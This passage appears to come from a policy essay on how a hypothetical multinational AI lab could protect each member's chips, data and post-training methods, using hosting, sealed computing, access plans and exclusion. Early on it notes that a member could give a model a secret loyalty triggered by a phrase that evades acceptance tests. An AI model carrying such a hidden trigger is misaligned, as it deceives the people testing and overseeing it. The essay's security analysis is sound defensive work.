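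Imitation copies the model's behaviour without revealing how C trained it. Brown and colleagues note that imitations usually perform significantly worse than the original. A would therefore still benefit from C's method when training its next model. However, post-training largely determines how a model answers, so the answers may contain much of what C contributed.

Acceptance tests are also weaker for AI models. ITER could put every maker's cable through the same test, but nobody can test a model on every possible question. If C had given the model a secret loyalty that only a certain phrase triggered, the model would pass any test that left the phrase out. A would therefore want to read C's training code.

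### When a training run fails

In-kind delivery works best when each member can finish its part before anyone combines the parts. Suppose instead that C's method runs on A's chips and keeps drawing on B's data. On the twelfth day of post-training, the model's test scores collapse. One of A's chips may be returning wrong numbers, a damaged batch of B's text may have reached the model, or one of C's settings may be wrong.

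When a training run fails, engineers would normally compare all the records from around that time and read the code that was running, which here would mean opening every member's code at once. ITER's engineers could measure the misshapen edges of the vacuum vessel, but a failed training run may leave no defect that is as easy to measure, because all three members' work changes the same set of weights.

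The members could replace one part at a time, rerunning the failed stage with a published post-training method instead of C's, then with public data instead of B's, and then on chips other than A's. If the fault disappeared after one change, they would know where to look without reading the code. Each rerun uses expensive computing time, though. And if the fault occurs only when C's method is used with certain text in B's data on A's chips, any of these changes will make it disappear without explaining it.

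### Hosted components

Members do not have to deliver everything, which is the best reply to these problems. C could keep its software on its own computers and let the laboratory use it as a service. A would see the inputs and outputs, but not the code.

Hosting the whole method in C's country would mean sending C the weights. At 10 gigabytes a day, the transfer would take 100 days each way. Under the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, transfers above the limit must go on encrypted physical media, and each protected area that holds weights must be in a single facility. They acknowledge that these rules could make training across several sites impossible.

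It would be more practical for C to host only the grader. A would run the model at its own site and send the answers to C, which would return the scores. This involves much less data, and A would not see how the grader works. But the software that adjusts the weights would still run on A's machines, so this arrangement would not protect any secrets in that software. A could also collect enough answers and scores to train an imitation of the grader.

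Hosting lets C refuse further service if A breaks the rules, a power that a supplier loses on delivery. The others would need a guarantee that C would not use this power in an unrelated dispute.

### Sealed computing environments

A sealed computing environment lets C run its software on A's machines without showing it to A. The hardware encrypts the working memory with keys that the machine's operator does not have. Before C sends anything secret, the hardware produces a signed record of the software it has loaded. C checks the record against the version the members approved and then releases the key to its encrypted code. B could protect its data the same way.

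Chips that can do this are already on sale. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a recent generation of AI chips protects weights, questions and answers in memory and on the links between processors, and explains that the signed record depends on keys that trace back to the manufacturer. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the slowdown from such protection is less than 7 percent for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

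Those figures are for running a finished model. Training is harder to seal because many more chips must constantly exchange data. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes several AI chips working inside one sealed virtual machine and says that this makes large-scale training possible on machines the user does not trust. But training a leading model takes thousands of chips spread over many machines, and nobody seems to have publicly demonstrated a full training run of that size in sealed hardware.

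Older equipment is more limited. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) considers AI chips that cannot be sealed and finds that training a large model entirely within a sealed ordinary processor is often impractical. It proposes keeping the model and the most important steps in the sealed processor, sending the heavy calculations to the unprotected chips and checking a random part of the results. The checks can catch an operator who tampers with the calculations, but the method does not hide everything the unprotected chips process.

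A's control of the building is a more serious problem. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial chipmakers do not claim to protect against physical attacks, and that the Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of their protection. A cloud customer may accept this because the cloud company has little reason to take apart its own machines. C cannot assume the same of a rival government. If a company in A's country made the chips, C would also have to trust that company not to help A forge the signed record.

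C could reduce the risk by inspecting a sample of the chips and posting guards beside the machines. Better protection has to come from the manufacturer, and Thiergart and colleagues expect new security features to take years to develop.

Sealing also makes a failed run harder to investigate. *AI Security Priorities* calls for giving post-training the same protection as running finished models, but notes that designers must balance this protection against the need to monitor the system. Records detailed enough to explain a failure may also reveal part of the method.

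### A small mixed team

When substitution and limited records do not explain a failure, somebody has to read all the code. Each member could appoint two engineers to a team that works in a guarded room without phones or an internet connection. The team would tell everyone else the cause and the repair, but not how each member's software works.

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues includes some suitable rules. Two authorised people must be in the restricted area at all times, and everyone without the highest clearance needs an escort. The standard also bans interactive programming where the weights are, so the team would have to write each diagnostic program elsewhere, then test it and have it signed before using it. That might turn an afternoon's work into several days.

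Six people would then know all the secrets, including two from A who had read C's method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues instead recommend that nobody belong to more than one secret compartment at the highest of their five security levels. They admit this is particularly difficult in AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas.

A safer version would use only engineers from B, since A and C both trust it. This would keep A and C from seeing each other's code, but it would make B's engineers very attractive targets for spies. B would also learn how to do every part of the work, which A and C might not want even though they trust B.

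### Licences and access plans by person

Outside that team, a technology control plan would specify what each person can open. The software would need individual accounts, separate permissions for each set of files, and a record of each time someone opens or copies a file. A's engineers could work on the chips and use the finished model but could not open C's files. The same limits would have to apply to their AI assistants. Because current American export law probably does not cover general training methods, the laboratory or its members would have to write most of these restrictions themselves.

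A technology control plan protects a large body of code much better than an idea, because copying thousands of files leaves a record, and an engineer can hear the main point over lunch without leaving one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who worried most about leaks through people, including careless remarks and conference talks. This is informed opinion rather than a count of actual thefts.

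The study describes how access rules tighten as the likely attacker becomes more capable:

- At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
- The third introduces formal compartments, each with its own list of members and non-disclosure agreement.
- At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, and opening the most sensitive material takes two people. The laboratory may also plant false details in documents to help trace a leak.
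- The fifth adds completely isolated networks, separate suppliers for different compartments and bans on travel. Staff may even have to live on site.

B could divide its own work in a similar way. *AI Integrity* suggests giving different stages of data filtering to different teams, so that no single insider understands the whole process. It also calls protecting such methods a field that is still "significantly underdeveloped".

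C's researchers cannot develop their method in complete isolation, because they need to know how the raw model behaves, which depends on B's data, and how their software performs on A's chips. The researchers will miss ways to improve the model if the rules are too strict, but A will gradually learn the method if C relaxes the rules whenever a conversation would be useful.

Strict vetting is more useful against outsiders, since it may uncover an engineer whom a foreign government is paying or threatening. But A's engineers may be fully qualified for their jobs and still be loyal to A, and no background check would solve that problem.

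### Excluding a member

A and B could exclude C by closing its accounts and sending its staff home. C would then lose access to the chips, the data and the model, which would protect whatever A and B developed afterwards.

It would not undo earlier exchanges. C's engineers would remember what they had learned about A's software and B's recipe. A and B would keep the finished model and any of C's code they had copied. The Space Station partners still needed Russia's half of the station, but A and B would need C much less once it had handed over a finished model, unless C kept part of its method hosted or sealed.

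Excluding A would be much harder, because B and C would lose the site and the chips, while A would still have the weights in its building. Keeping backup copies of the weights and enough computing power in B's country would make the threat of exclusion more believable, but it would also be much more expensive. A second copy would need as much protection as the first.

The members could instead exclude one rival, such as C, from the start. Forethought accepts that more participants could make security harder. C's engineers would then have no legitimate way to see A's software, but C would become an outsider with its own post-training method and a strong reason to steal the rest.

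Forethought would try to reduce that incentive by offering states that stopped training leading models a share of the project's equity and cheap, restricted access to its model. Because these states could put questions to the model, the laboratory would have to watch for attempts to imitate it by the same states it was trying to reassure.

### Publishing what need not be secret

The laboratory could follow CERN's example and publish some of its work, such as file formats, safety tests, general descriptions of the data, and methods that competitors already know. Staff from A and C could then discuss these freely, and the security team could concentrate on fewer files.

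The lab would have to keep the weights and C's newest method secret. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that governments and developers may also have to restrict the publication of dangerous methods. It adds that the security of methods has probably received less attention than that of weights.

The laboratory might be able to publish many of its methods after a fixed delay and lose little of its lead, because methods become outdated quickly. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months, according to figures cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. If that continued, someone using two-year-old methods would need about eight times as much computing power as someone using the latest ones.

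There are important exceptions to the average. The transformer, published in 2017, is still the basic design of most language models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise considering whether others are likely to discover a method independently and whether the method could enable harmful uses. The risk of harmful uses could be a reason to keep C's method secret for longer than its age would suggest, because even a small team may be able to apply a post-training method to a model that is free to download.
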